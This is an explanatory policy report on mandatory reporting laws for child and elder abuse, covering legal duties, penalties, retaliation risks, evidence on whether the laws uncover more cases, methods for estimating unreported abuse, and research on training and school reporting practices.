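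A Home Office spokesman replied that there were "no religious exemptions" for people working or volunteering with children. Both statements can be true, because a priest who runs a youth club would have to report an admission he heard there, but perhaps not the same admission heard in the confessional. Western Australia lists ministers of religion as mandated reporters, according to the WA Government's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in WA*, so their duty to report depends less on how the law classifies what they were doing at the time.

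Wisconsin's exception for older adults is the most flexible of those Kohn and colleagues describe. A professional need not report if she believes a report would not be in the person's best interest, but she must write her reason in the case file. Under the state's manual, she should consider the person's wishes, the importance of keeping their trust, and the risk that a report would achieve nothing or make matters worse. No official can overrule her, but the victim may be able to sue if her decision was unreasonable and harm followed.

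This suits an older woman who understands her situation and asks her doctor not to report it. It is riskier for someone with dementia, because a doctor who wants to avoid trouble with the family can persuade himself that silence is kinder. The written reason gives some protection because a court can read it later, but no outsider reads it at the time.

New York has almost no general duty to report. For older people living at home, it requires reports only from social services officials who have reason to believe that someone has committed a crime against a person receiving their services. Police officers and various professionals have a wider duty towards residents of facilities that the state runs or licenses. Anyone else may report voluntarily, and the state protects those who do so in good faith from lawsuits.

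### Penalties and immunity

The English Act has no criminal penalty for failing to report. According to the factsheet, millions of people work or volunteer with children, and the threat of prosecution might frighten away volunteers such as parents who help with a sports team. An adult who fails to report may instead be referred to a professional regulator or to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which can ban people from working with children. These sanctions could end a teacher's career but are a minor threat to a parent who coaches football on Saturdays. Under the Irish Act, failing to report is not a crime either.

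Many American laws punish failure to report, but prosecutions like the four in Iowa are rare. One reason is that a failure to report is usually discovered only if the abuse is. Another is probably that the threshold is vague. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had reasonable cause for suspicion, and two paediatricians could easily disagree about that.

A civil claim may be a more realistic threat, especially to an institution that can pay damages. Minnesota lets a vulnerable adult sue a mandated reporter who negligently or intentionally failed to report. Washington's statute does not mention such claims, but the state's supreme court allowed them. It reasoned that the legislature would not have given good-faith reporters immunity from civil liability unless such liability could exist. Alaska's supreme court refused to infer a right to sue from its state's law.

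Immunity addresses a different fear, that of lawsuits and privacy complaints. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial institutions and eligible employees from liability when they report in good faith the suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over. Under the English Act, a report does not breach any duty of confidence. These protections are worth having, but an aide is probably less afraid of a lawsuit than of the son dismissing her.

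### Reporting under threat

Confidential reporting does not fully solve this problem. If only the aide sees the bruises and an investigator arrives two days after her last visit, the son can guess who called. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model such situations with an authority, a suspect, and a monitor who knows what the suspect has done. The suspect cannot see whether the monitor has reported, but can see whether the authority intervenes, and threatens to retaliate against the monitor if it does.

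Suppose the aide would lose *L* if she were dismissed and *s* if she stayed silent, where *s* includes a bad conscience and the small risk of a penalty. The agency visits with probability *v*₁ if she reports and *v*₀ if she doesn't, and the son dismisses her after any visit. Reporting then raises her chance of dismissal by *v*₁ − *v*₀, so she reports only if *L* × (*v*₁ − *v*₀) is less than *s*.

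Let *L* be 10 and *s* be 3. If the agency always visits after a report and never otherwise, she loses 10 by reporting, which is more than *s*, so she stays silent. The son loses nothing by making the threat, because no visit ever comes and he never has to dismiss her. Now suppose the agency visits 80 percent of similar households even without a report. Reporting then raises her chance of dismissal by only 20 percentage points, for an expected loss of 2, which is less than *s*, so she reports. The threat also becomes harder for the son to keep up, because he would have to dismiss a useful aide after most routine visits even if she had said nothing.

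An agency that cannot make so many visits could get the same gap by visiting 20 percent of households routinely and acting on only 40 percent of reports. The aide would again report, but the agency would ignore most reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that ties its response too closely to reports can stop people from reporting, and that it should deliberately blur the link between the two.

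Few people would accept a child protection agency that ignored credible reports at random. Making some routine visits, or presenting an urgent visit as routine, is easier to defend. The agency could also reduce *L*, for example by having someone other than the son employ the aide. Raising the penalty for silence also works, but only by making the aide fear the law more than losing her job.

### Whether a new duty brings more cases to light

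Legislatures often pass these laws on thin evidence. In March 2025, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the British government's case for new regulation, judged the first impact assessment for the bill containing the English duty "not fit for purpose" (*RPC opinion*). The Home Office then submitted a revised version.

Western Australia offers the clearest test of what happens when a place first adopts a duty to report. From 1 January 2009, its doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers had to report child sexual abuse, but not physical abuse. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020) tracked reports from all sources, including the general public, and counted each child at most once a year. It also tracked reports in Victoria, another Australian state, which had required reports of both kinds of abuse since 1993.

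| Years | Western Australia, sexual abuse (duty from 2009) | Western Australia, physical abuse (no duty) | Victoria, sexual abuse (duty throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–08 | about 310 | about 350 | about 335 |
| 2009–10 | about 540 | 485 in 2009 | about 335 in 2009, 478 in 2010 |
| 2011–12 | about 630 | 380 to 400 | 493 in 2011, 580 in 2012 |

The figures are children reported per 100,000. In Western Australia the rate for sexual abuse roughly doubled and stayed high. The rate for physical abuse also jumped in 2009, probably because the new law and its publicity made people more alert to abuse in general, but it soon fell most of the way back. The contrast is good evidence that the duty contributed to the lasting rise in sexual abuse reports. The state had also trained professionals and run a long public discussion of sexual abuse, so the duty may not explain all of it.

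Between the first and last periods, Western Australia's rate rose by about 320, but Victoria's also rose by about 200 without a change in its law. Subtracting Victoria's increase from Western Australia's leaves only about 120 to attribute to the new law. That estimate is probably too low, since Victoria held its own major inquiries into child abuse during those years, but national publicity may well have caused some of the later increase in Western Australia.

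Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016) studied the same law earlier, but looked only at reports from the professions with the new duty. According to the summary in *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse*, yearly reports from these professions rose by a factor of 3.7, investigations tripled and confirmed cases doubled. In its review of the study, Mandate Now (2016), a British campaign for mandatory reporting, says that confirmed cases rose from about 160 a year to about 380 in 2011 and 2012, and that teachers' reports rose from about 220 a year to about 2,600.

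Kohn and colleagues seem to misread this study when they cite it as evidence that such laws may produce a short-term rise in reports but no sustained effect. According to their own footnote, reports tripled by 2010 and then held steady until 2012. A successful law would produce a permanently higher rate of reports, but that rate need not keep rising.

The extra reports were less accurate on average. If investigations tripled while confirmed cases doubled, the share of investigations that confirmed abuse fell by about a third. Mandate Now calls the fall modest, which understates it. Even so, about twice as many children a year had a confirmed case, and a law with that effect could justify many extra investigations.

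Longer records show how easy it is to overstate the law's effect. *Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls* (Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues, 2017) tracked reports in Victoria over twenty years. Reports that ended in a confirmed case, a finding of harm or a referral to services rose twelvefold for boys and nearly fivefold for girls. But most of that increase came between 2009 and 2012, about sixteen years after the duty began.

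Evidence from Canada covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues (2018), in *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?*, used a 2012 survey in which 18,561 adults answered questions about physical abuse, sexual abuse and violence between parents in their childhood, and about whether they had talked to someone from a child protection organisation before age sixteen. Ontario passed the first Canadian reporting law in 1965, and the other provinces followed by 1981.

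Among people who recalled maltreatment, 4.1 percent of those born in or before 1965 remembered such contact. The share was 8.6 percent among those born after 1965 but no later than the year of their province's law, and 15.3 percent among those born after that year. The rise was steepest for severe abuse. Among people who had been kicked, punched, choked or burned more than ten times, contact rose from 11.6 percent in the oldest group to 43.9 percent in the youngest, though these figures come from small samples.

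Tonmyr and colleagues conclude that the laws increased contact, but they acknowledge that changing social attitudes could also have done so. One of their results supports that explanation. Among people who recalled none of the three kinds of maltreatment, contact rose from 1.1 to 2.9 percent. After adjustment for income, education and other characteristics, the odds of contact in the youngest group were 3.1 times those in the oldest, not far below the 4.2 times among people who recalled maltreatment. Child protection organisations were apparently reaching more families of every kind. However, the study counts a child born in Quebec in 1970 as born before the province's 1974 law, even though she spent most of her childhood under it, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

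American studies of child protection are less encouraging. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), whose results Kohn and colleagues describe, found no correlation between states' reporting policies and their rates of reported or confirmed abuse. Ho and colleagues found much the same for universal mandates. But every US state has had some duty to report child abuse since the 1960s, so these studies compare broader duties with narrower ones, whereas Western Australia went from no legal duty to a narrow one. A first duty for teachers and doctors may uncover many cases, while extending it to everyone else uncovers few.

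The evidence on elder abuse is poorer. Kohn and colleagues found five studies of whether mandatory reporting raises the number of reports. Two found an increase and three did not, but each of those three had limits. The Alabama emergency department study could not measure the effect of the law because of its design. Daly and colleagues (2003) compared the forty-four states that had a duty with the six that did not, and could easily have missed a moderate effect with so few states in the second group. Carey's study covered only financial exploitation. In a separate 2003 analysis, Jogerst and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Daly's, did find more reports where the law required them. They suggested that public education and professional training might account for some of the difference.

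The remaining study examined Washington State's law, which took effect in July 1985. Fredriksen (1989) compared the following six months with the same months a year earlier and found that the rate of reports almost doubled. Six months is too short to tell whether the increase lasted. Many of the extra reports were of little use to the agency. The rate of cases that were inappropriate or ended in lost contact rose by 56 percent, and the rate of cases where the person was no longer at risk or another agency had taken over rose by 38 percent.

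Investigators confirmed abuse in about 18 percent of Fredriksen's cases, and the share hardly changed after the law. If reports rise from 100 to 190 and that share stays the same, confirmed cases rise from 18 to about 34. An unchanged substantiation rate is therefore consistent with mandatory reporting finding more abuse, although Kohn and colleagues treat it as a sign that it does not. The additional cases may have been milder, and some might have come to light later without the law. None of the five studies shows whether the older people were safer afterwards, and Kohn and colleagues found no direct evidence elsewhere that they were.

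## Measuring how many cases observers miss

An agency's files leave out cases that nobody reported, so even a large change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. If reports double, abuse may have become more common, or observers may be reporting more of the abuse that already existed. A fall is just as ambiguous. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*, a blog post about federal figures for that year, argues that recent declines in reports and confirmed victims are too affected by changes in state policy and practice to show that maltreatment itself has declined. To estimate the detection rate, researchers need information that did not pass through the agency.

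### Asking the victims

A well-known American figure is that only one case of elder abuse in 24 reaches the authorities. It comes from *Under the Radar* (2011), by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging, which compared two surveys of New York State. In the first, interviewers called random phone numbers in 2009 and completed 4,156 interviews about people aged 60 or over, including 156 in which a proxy answered. They asked only about mistreatment by someone the person trusted, such as a relative or a paid carer. In the second, agencies that help victims, including adult protective services, police forces and prosecutors, reported how many victims they had served in 2008.

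In the interviews, 76 people in every 1,000 described mistreatment in the past year. The agencies had served 11,432 victims, or 3.24 for every 1,000 older residents. The rate found in the interviews was therefore 23.5 times the rate of victims served by the agencies.

The result depends on what counted as abuse. A single theft or slap counted. Insults counted only if they had happened more than ten times in the year and the person called them very serious. A carer's failure to help with washing or shopping counted if it had happened more than ten times or if the person considered it at least somewhat serious. A looser rule for insults would have widened the gap.

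| Type of abuse | Victims per 1,000, from interviews | Victims per 1,000, from agencies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 18.3 | 0.32 | 57 |
| Financial | 42.1 | 0.96 | 44 |
| Physical and sexual | 22.4 | 1.13 (physical only) | 20 |
| Emotional | 16.4 | 1.37 | 12 |
| Any | 76.0 | 3.24 | 23.5 |

Agencies missed neglect and theft most often. Financial institutions made only 1.1 percent of the referrals, although the agencies did not know who had referred about half of their cases. The low ratio for emotional abuse is surprising, since insults leave no visible injuries. The strict rule for counting insults may partly explain it. Agencies may also record emotional abuse as a second problem in cases referred for another reason.

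The interviews also show that agency counts alone are a poor measure of how well a region finds abuse. New York City had the highest rate of known victims, at 3.79 per 1,000, compared with 2.73 in the region around Albany. But people in the city also described much more abuse, so the ratio of described to known cases was about 24 there and 20 around Albany. With only 544 interviews in the Albany region, the order could easily be the other way round.

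Chance matters less for the state as a whole. About 316 people described abuse in the past year, and sampling error alone would put the ratio between 21 and 26. The agency figures are a bigger concern. Of the 31 local offices for the aging that replied, 23 had served victims but only 8 could retrieve any data about them, which makes the gap look too wide. The agencies also counted people they had served, so a reported case may not appear if the agency turned the call away. However, the adult protective services data included some abuse by people the victim had no reason to trust, which makes the gap look too narrow.

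The interviews excluded people in nursing homes and other licensed facilities, and people who could not give their marital status, age and date of birth. When someone was too ill to talk, the interviewer asked a person in regular contact with them to answer instead, and that person might be the one neglecting them. The researchers had tested the questionnaire on ten people the city already knew were victims. Nine described some mistreatment, but the tenth, who had cognitive impairment, did not.

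Other writers have applied the New York figure beyond what it measured. Lees Haggerty, Ojelabi and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways to Safety*, write that as few as one case in 24 reaches adult protective services. The New York count also included police, prosecutors and several other services, so the share reaching adult protective services alone would be smaller. They use the figure to introduce a study of mandated reporters, but it cannot show how many cases mandated reporters miss, because New York has almost no general duty to report elder abuse.

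Estimates of how many cases go unreported vary widely with what is counted. *Under the Radar* cites a 1998 national study, which included self-neglect and estimated that about one case in six was reported. It also cites an estimate by the MetLife Mature Market Institute that one in five cases of financial exploitation comes to light, compared with one in 44 in New York. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported on a more recent survey of about 8,600 older residents of New York City. In that survey, 14.9 percent had experienced abuse or crime since turning 60, and 51.4 percent of those victims had not told the police. Nearly half had, but the survey counted crime as well as abuse, and it is much easier to report a stranger who stole a handbag than a son who empties the bank account.

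### Asking the professionals

Small children cannot answer a telephone survey, so the US government has surveyed adults who meet them through work. *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS-4)*, by Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues, describes the most recent round of this survey, which Congress first ordered in 1974. The researchers chose 122 counties to represent the country and recruited 10,791 professionals there as "sentinels" from police departments, public schools, day care centres, hospitals, shelters and similar places. For three months in 2005 or 2006, the sentinels filled in a form about every maltreated child they came across.

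The researchers received 6,208 of these forms. They also collected records of children being investigated by the 126 child protection agencies in those counties. They removed duplicates, so that a child listed by both a teacher and a nurse counted once, and scaled the numbers up to a full year and the whole country. The estimate was 17.2 maltreated children per 1,000, or more than 1.25 million, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

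Comparing the two sets of records shows which children a professional had recognised but the agency had not investigated. In the third round, in 1993, agencies investigated only 26 percent of the seriously injured children. Schools recognised more maltreated children than any other source, but agencies investigated only 16 percent of the children schools recognised.

A child may have gone uninvestigated because a teacher kept quiet, or because she called the agency and it decided not to investigate, so observers shouldn't be blamed for every such case. The fourth round included two extra surveys to help separate these explanations. In one, researchers asked the staff who screen calls what criteria they used, then applied those criteria to the children whom nobody had investigated. If a child met the criteria, most likely nobody had called. In the other, sentinels read short descriptions of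 maltreatment and answered questions about their standards for reporting such cases.

The method's main weakness is that it can count only children whom a professional recognised or an agency investigated. If sentinels and agencies together know of half of all seriously injured children, an investigation rate of 26 percent among the known children would be only 13 percent among all of them. The sentinels also include no grandparents, neighbours or family doctors in private practice, so a child whom only these people worry about is counted only if the agency investigates.

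The count also depends on the definition of maltreatment, and Sedlak and colleagues used two. The Harm Standard generally requires demonstrable harm, while the Endangerment Standard adds children whom a sentinel thought to be in danger or whose maltreatment an agency had confirmed. The Harm Standard is so strict that it leaves out many children in confirmed cases. Medical Xpress also gives the number of victims known to agencies in 2011, about 9 per 1,000 children. Dividing this by the Harm Standard figure of 17.2 gives about half, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of cases agencies find, because many of those 9 would not be among the 17.2 and the two figures are five years apart.

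The earlier rounds collected data in 1979–80, 1986 and 1993. No fifth round seems to have followed, so the best American count of children agencies miss is now about twenty years old. APSAC (2023), an American professional society on child abuse, has called for a new count. The federal Administration for Children and Families has supported five research groups in a different approach, linking records that public bodies already keep.

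### Matching one record against another

A nursing home resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. The bill exists whether or not the home reports the injury. An auditor can therefore use the bills to check how many of these injuries the home reported, without asking the resident or relying on the staff to remember.

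*Incidents of Potential Abuse and Neglect at Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2019), by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, estimated how many incidents of potential abuse and neglect nursing facilities failed to report. The auditors began with 37,607 hospital claims from 2016 for residents who had gone to an emergency room straight from a nursing facility, with one of 580 diagnoses that the auditors considered high-risk, such as head injuries and fractures. They drew a sample of 256 claims from eight states and obtained the medical records. State inspectors then judged whether the facility should have reported each incident.

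They decided that it should have in 51 cases. Of these, 24 involved possible neglect, 3 possible abuse and 24 an "injury of unknown source". In one case of possible neglect, the home gave a meal tray with liquids to a man who had a feeding tube and was under strict orders to take nothing by mouth. Five days later, a hospital found that he had aspiration pneumonia.

The homes had failed to report 43 of the 51 incidents, or 84 percent. Someone else had reported 3 of those 43, so the state inspectors had not heard about 40 of the 51, or 78 percent. The 78 percent figure is a better measure of what the authorities miss than the 84 percent figure, which better reflects how well the homes obey the law. From the sample, the auditors estimated that 7,831 such incidents occurred in the country that year and that homes did not report 6,608 of them.

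The 84 percent figure is based on only 51 incidents, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 94 percent. The figure is also a share of the incidents that homes should have reported, some of which will have had innocent causes. An injury of unknown source, for example, is one that nobody saw happen or that the resident could not explain, and that looks suspicious because of its location, its extent or the number of injuries. A resident with dementia who fell at night could meet this definition. Most of the homes that replied to the auditors said they had not thought the incidents met the reporting rules, and the inspector general partly agreed, blaming unclear federal guidance.

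A later audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (September 2025), covered far more cases but a simpler event. Nursing homes must complete assessments for each resident, which include a question about falls. The auditors found 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that had caused a major injury and a hospital stay, and matched each one to the assessment the home had to complete when the resident left for hospital. The homes had left out 18,369 of the falls. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) had put the share at 55 percent for home health agencies.

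The government publishes each nursing home's rate of serious falls so that families can compare homes. Homes with the lowest published rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls the auditors found, while those with the highest had failed to report about one-third. One large New York home had the top overall rating of five stars and a published rate of 1.3 percent, well below the national average of 3.4, but it had reported only 3 of its 13 serious falls. A family comparing homes by this rate could well pick the one with the least complete reporting.

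A fall that puts someone in hospital is about as easy to notice as any harm in a nursing home. If homes leave out more than two in five of these falls, their reports of rough handling or missed meals are unlikely to be more complete. The comparison is imperfect because a fall is not abuse, and leaving a box blank is different from failing to call an investigator. The HHS Office of Inspector General did not establish why homes left the falls out, though it notes that reporting them can lower a home's published scores.

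Matching observers' reports against a second record requires one that somebody makes for a different reason. This works for broken bones, which hospitals record, but not for stolen rings, insults or a slap that leaves no mark. It also misses cases that never reach a hospital, and an abusive carer has good reason to avoid one.

### Estimating the total from two lists

With one more assumption, two overlapping lists can be used to estimate the total number of cases, including those on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

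Suppose a hospital lists 200 abused people in a town, the protection agency has reports about 150, and 30 are on both lists. Of the 200 hospital cases, 30 reached the agency, or 15 percent. If the agency hears about the same share of everyone else, then its 150 cases are 15 percent of the total, and the total is 150 ÷ 0.15 = 1,000. The two lists contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different people, so 680 are on neither.

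The estimate assumes that being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other, which is usually false. Hospital staff are often mandated reporters, so going to hospital can lead to a report, and severe injuries are likely to put a person on both lists. If hospital cases are twice as likely as others to reach the agency, the agency hears about only 7.5 percent of victims who never went to hospital. The 120 people on the report list but not the hospital list then represent 1,600 victims, and the total is 1,800.

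| Chance that a hospital case reaches the agency, compared with other cases | Total | On neither list | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 600 | 280 | 25% |
| The same | 1,000 | 680 | 15% |
| Twice as high | 1,800 | 1,480 | 8% |
| Four times as high | 3,400 | 3,080 | 4% |

The counts are 200, 150 and 30 in every row, so they cannot show which row is right. The first row could be true if most reports came from schools and most hospital cases were babies. Usually, though, some people are more visible than others to all observers, which makes 1,000 too low. A third list, perhaps from the police, would let an analyst check some of the overlaps, but only with a new assumption about how all three lists are related.

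People with no chance of being on either list are a harder problem. If the town had another thousand victims who never see a doctor, teacher or neighbour, all three counts would stay the same. The method estimates how many people could have been on a list, so treating that estimate as the total number of victims assumes that every victim had some chance of being listed.

Ordinary errors in the lists can also change the estimate a lot. If 50 of the 150 reports are false and the hospital's cases are all real, the report list contains only 100 victims, and the estimate falls to 200 × 100 ÷ 30, or about 670. If instead clerks fail to match 10 of the 30 people on both lists because of misspelt names, the estimate rises to 1,500. Even with perfect lists, chance alone could easily shift an estimate based on an overlap of 30 to anywhere between about 700 and 1,300.

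### Small children and adults who do not speak

None of these methods works well for very young children, since a two-year-old can't be interviewed. The Canadian researchers who asked adults about their childhoods could go back further than any agency's files, but few people remember being two, and the answers describe how agencies worked decades ago. A sentinel may see a toddler at a day care centre or a hospital, but many toddlers spend their days at home. The US National Academies single out young children when they describe the obstacles to learning about abuse by caregivers.

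Even the figures for deaths, which ought to be the easiest cases to count, are unreliable. According to Child Welfare Monitor, some states have acknowledged that the declines they reported in child maltreatment deaths for 2024 came from changes and errors in counting.

The two-list estimate can fail completely for infants, because the doctor who treats a baby is often the person who reports the injury. Suppose a hospital treats 100 abused infants and reports 90 of them, and nobody else reports any. All 90 names on the report list are also on the hospital list, so the estimated total is 100 × 90 ÷ 90 = 100. The estimate would still be 100 if a thousand other infants had injuries that no doctor saw.

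Matching records is probably the best of these methods for an adult who does not speak. The rule on injuries of unknown source helps, because the resident's inability to explain an injury is part of what makes it reportable. But records can be matched only if someone sends him to hospital, and the home that may have harmed him writes many of the records the inspectors read.

A more direct check would be to have a nurse who does not work for the carers examine a random sample of people who cannot complain for themselves. This would find untreated injuries, bedsores and malnutrition, though not theft or insults. But someone else would have to consent for each person, and that might be the person mistreating them.

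## Helping observers recognise mistreatment and report it

Two nursery workers see the same burn on a child's arm. One takes it for an accident, and the other suspects the father but says nothing, so the agency never hears about the child. The first worker needs to learn what a deliberate burn looks like. The second may already know, but needs some reason to think that a call would be safe and would help.

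A designer who confuses failure to recognise mistreatment with failure to report it can waste a lot of effort. Suppose a school's staff recognise 90 percent of mistreated pupils but report only 20 percent of those they recognise, so they report 18 percent of all mistreated pupils. A course that taught them to recognise every case would raise this to just 20 percent, while doubling the share of recognised cases they report would raise it to 36. If they instead recognised 20 percent and reported 90 percent of those, the same course would raise the share of mistreated pupils they report from 18 percent to 90.

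### How much schools differ

The best evidence on which failure matters more comes from Michigan. In an earlier policy brief, Jacob and Ryan found that referral rates varied widely between the state's school districts, and even between schools in the same district (*Child Maltreatment and Academic Performance*). In high-poverty schools, child protective services had quite often investigated a third of the pupils. Poorer districts generally had more investigations, with important exceptions. These figures cannot show whether the variation comes from differences among the children or among the staff.

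Baron, Baum and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*. The team includes researchers from both the school-entry study and the Florida study of school closures. They linked Michigan's public school records to reports made to child protective services from 2017 to 2024. In some schools almost no pupil had a report between kindergarten and fifth grade (roughly ages five to eleven), while in others more than half did.

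To estimate each school's tendency to report, the researchers used value-added methods, which economists developed largely to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. These methods predict an outcome from what is known about the pupils and compare the prediction with what happened. If the pupils' records suggest that 10 percent of them would have a report at an average school, but 15 percent have one, the school's tendency is 5 percentage points above average.

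Differences between the children could still explain those 5 points, because school records may show poverty and absences but not a violent stepfather. The researchers therefore looked at pupils who changed schools. If staff practices cause the gap, a child who moves from an average school to this one should become about 5 points more likely to have a report, but if the cause is hidden trouble in the school's families, her chance should barely change because her own family is the same. In Michigan, the estimates correctly predicted the changes among movers on average, which is what the researchers mean by "forecast-unbiased".

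This test assumes that families who move to high-reporting schools are not getting worse faster than families who move to low-reporting ones. Families often move after a divorce or an eviction, which may well put a child at greater risk. The test still works if these moves are equally common in both directions, but not if families in crisis mostly move to areas where schools report a lot. It checks the estimates only on average, so the estimate for any one small school could be well off.

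School practices accounted for roughly 40 percent of the variation in reporting rates between schools. The rest must come from other things, including differences in the children's risk, so a high rate alone is poor evidence that a school's staff are overzealous. A school's practices can also raise its rate by finding children whom other schools would miss, so the figure does not mean that 40 percent of reports are mistaken.

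### Skill and willingness

Baron, Baum and colleagues built a model that divides staff's reporting practice into diagnostic skill and preferences, to find out which was at work. Skill is how well staff can tell high-risk children from others, and preferences determine how much suspicion they need before they report. Low skill corresponds fairly closely to failing to recognise mistreatment, and needing a lot of suspicion before reporting corresponds fairly closely to staying silent about it.

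A much simpler model than theirs shows how one could tell the two apart from data. Suppose staff's impression of each pupil can be written as a number. Among pupils whom nobody mistreats, the numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among mistreated pupils, they follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but an average of *d*, so a larger *d* means greater skill. Staff report every pupil whose number is above a threshold *t*. They then report a share Φ(*d* − *t*) of the mistreated pupils and Φ(−*t*) of the others, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table applies this model to three invented schools, each with 1,000 pupils, of whom 50 are mistreated.

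| School | Skill (*d*) | Threshold (*t*) | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 15 | 63 | 20% |
| B, more willing | 1 | 1.0 | 25 | 151 | 14% |
| C, more skilled | 2 | 1.5 | 35 | 63 | 35% |

Staff at A and C are equally willing to report, since both do so once the chance of mistreatment reaches about one in eight. Staff at B are more willing, and report at about one in twelve. Compared with A, B makes ten more true reports and 88 more false ones, while C finds twenty more mistreated children without any extra false reports. If schools with similar pupils differed only in how willing their staff were to report, those that found more mistreated children would always make more false reports too.

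In the Michigan schools, differences in skill explained more than twice as much of the variation as differences in preferences. Schools that reported more also tended to be better at identifying high-risk cases.

This result is about differences between schools, which limits what it can show about silence. If staff at every Michigan school were equally afraid to report, fear would explain none of the variation but could still keep thousands of cases from being reported. The finding is good evidence that weaker schools could improve a great deal by becoming as skilled as the best ones, but much weaker evidence that silence is a small problem.

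Baron, Baum and colleagues also used the model to simulate policy changes. Better detection skill significantly increased welfare, meaning the benefits of reporting minus its harms. Recent proposals to reduce reporting rates, or to make them more equal between schools, generally lowered welfare because more high-risk cases went unreported. Some officials already treat fewer reports as a success. New York City's children's services commissioner, Jess Dannhauser, has presented a fall in teachers' reports as a significant accomplishment, according to an opinion article in Education Week (2025).

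The invented schools show how such a policy can backfire. Suppose an official orders School C to cut its reports from 98 to about 79, the number at School A. If the staff drop the cases they are least sure about, they make about 16 fewer false reports and miss about 3 more mistreated children. The cut is worthwhile only if missing one mistreated child does less harm than five or six needless investigations. Even after the cut, School C finds about twice as many mistreated children as School A at the same reporting rate.

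Any simulation of this kind must also weigh the two kinds of harm against each other, and people who think investigations do great damage will choose different weights. It needs to estimate which children were at high risk, even though investigators look only at those who were reported. A model can fill this gap by assuming that the risk to unreported children can be inferred from similar children at other schools. But if the measure of risk depends on what investigators later find, a school will look skilled when it reports the cases that the agency is inclined to confirm. And if investigators would use the time saved by fewer reports to look harder at the remaining cases, a simulation that ignores this will underestimate how well a policy of fewer reports would do.

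### Whether training can teach the skill

A school may be good at recognising and reporting mistreatment without its individual teachers being especially skilled. It could have small classes, a counsellor who has known the families for years, or a head teacher who asks about every unexplained absence and puts the answers together. A two-hour course cannot supply any of these, but it can teach the law and the signs of abuse. Researchers have tested whether such lessons make a difference.

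Walsh, Eggins and colleagues (2022), in *Child protection training for professionals to improve reporting of child abuse*, reviewed trials of this training for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. They found 11 trials, only three of them from the previous ten years, with 1,484 participants in total. According to Cochrane's summary, nine of the trials were in the United States, and the training ranged from a single two-hour workshop to six 90-minute seminars over a month.

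The table gives each effect in standard deviations so that readers can compare results from different tests. An effect of 1 means the average trained participant did better than about 84 percent of the untrained ones.

| What the trials measured | Participants | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases that participants said they had reported, three months later | 42 | 0.81 (0.18 to 1.43) | Very low |
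| Invented cases that participants said they would report | 87 | 1.81 (1.30 to 2.32) | Very low |
| Telling reportable cases from others | 25 | 0.94 (0.11 to 1.77) | Very low |
| Knowledge of the duty and how to report | 744 | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.21) | Low |
| Knowledge of child abuse in general | 154 | 0.68 (0.35 to 1.01) | Very low |
| Knowledge of child sexual abuse | 238 | 1.44 (0.43 to 2.45) | Very low |
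| Attitudes towards the duty | 741 | 0.61 (0.47 to 0.76) | Very low |

Every effect favours training, and several are large, but the reviewers rated their certainty as low or very low, mainly because the trials were few, mostly old and weakly designed. For example, participants generally knew whether they had been trained, which could easily affect how many reports they remembered making.

The largest effect is the easiest to misread, because a teacher who becomes more willing to report will report more of the invented cases even if she has learned nothing about telling abuse from accidents. A move from school A to school B would produce this result as readily as a move from A to C. The Michigan study's closest measure of the skill is a test of whether people can separate reportable cases from others, but only 25 people took it, and their result is consistent with a very large benefit or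 almost none. No trial counted reports in an agency's own records, and none measured whether the training did any harm, such as causing more false reports.

The two results with more than 700 participants appear to come from a single trial of iLookOut, an online course for people who look after children under five. Mathews, Yang and colleagues (2017) note in *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes* that American childcare workers care for more than seven million children but make less than 1 percent of all reports. In the course, the learner takes the role of a teacher of four-year-olds and decides how to respond as a story develops. Actors play the children, parents and colleagues, and the scenes are filmed from the teacher's point of view.

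The trial randomly assigned 762 childcare workers in Pennsylvania to two groups in the summer of 2014. One group took a test before and after the course, while the other took the test twice before doing the course. The trained group's average score on the 21 questions about the legal duty rose from 13.54 to 16.19. The other group's score went from 13.54 to 13.59, so practice at the test does not explain the gain. Participants got about a third of the questions wrong on the first test, although nearly four in five had already had some training about child abuse.

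After the course, some participants still thought they had to report any injury caused by a parent, or any bruise on a child under five. On two questions, only 10 and 20 percent of the trained group gave the right answer. Such errors would lead a conscientious worker to make false reports, so a course that increases her commitment to reporting without correcting them could lower precision.

Much of the gain also faded. The 201 people who retook the test after four months scored 15.16, down from 16.86 just after the course. Measured from the trained group's starting score, they had kept about half of their gain, although Mathews, Yang and colleagues describe the gains as largely sustained. A quarter of the decline came from one question, on which the share of correct answers fell from 44 percent to 1 percent. That looks more like a problem with the question or its scoring than forgetting.

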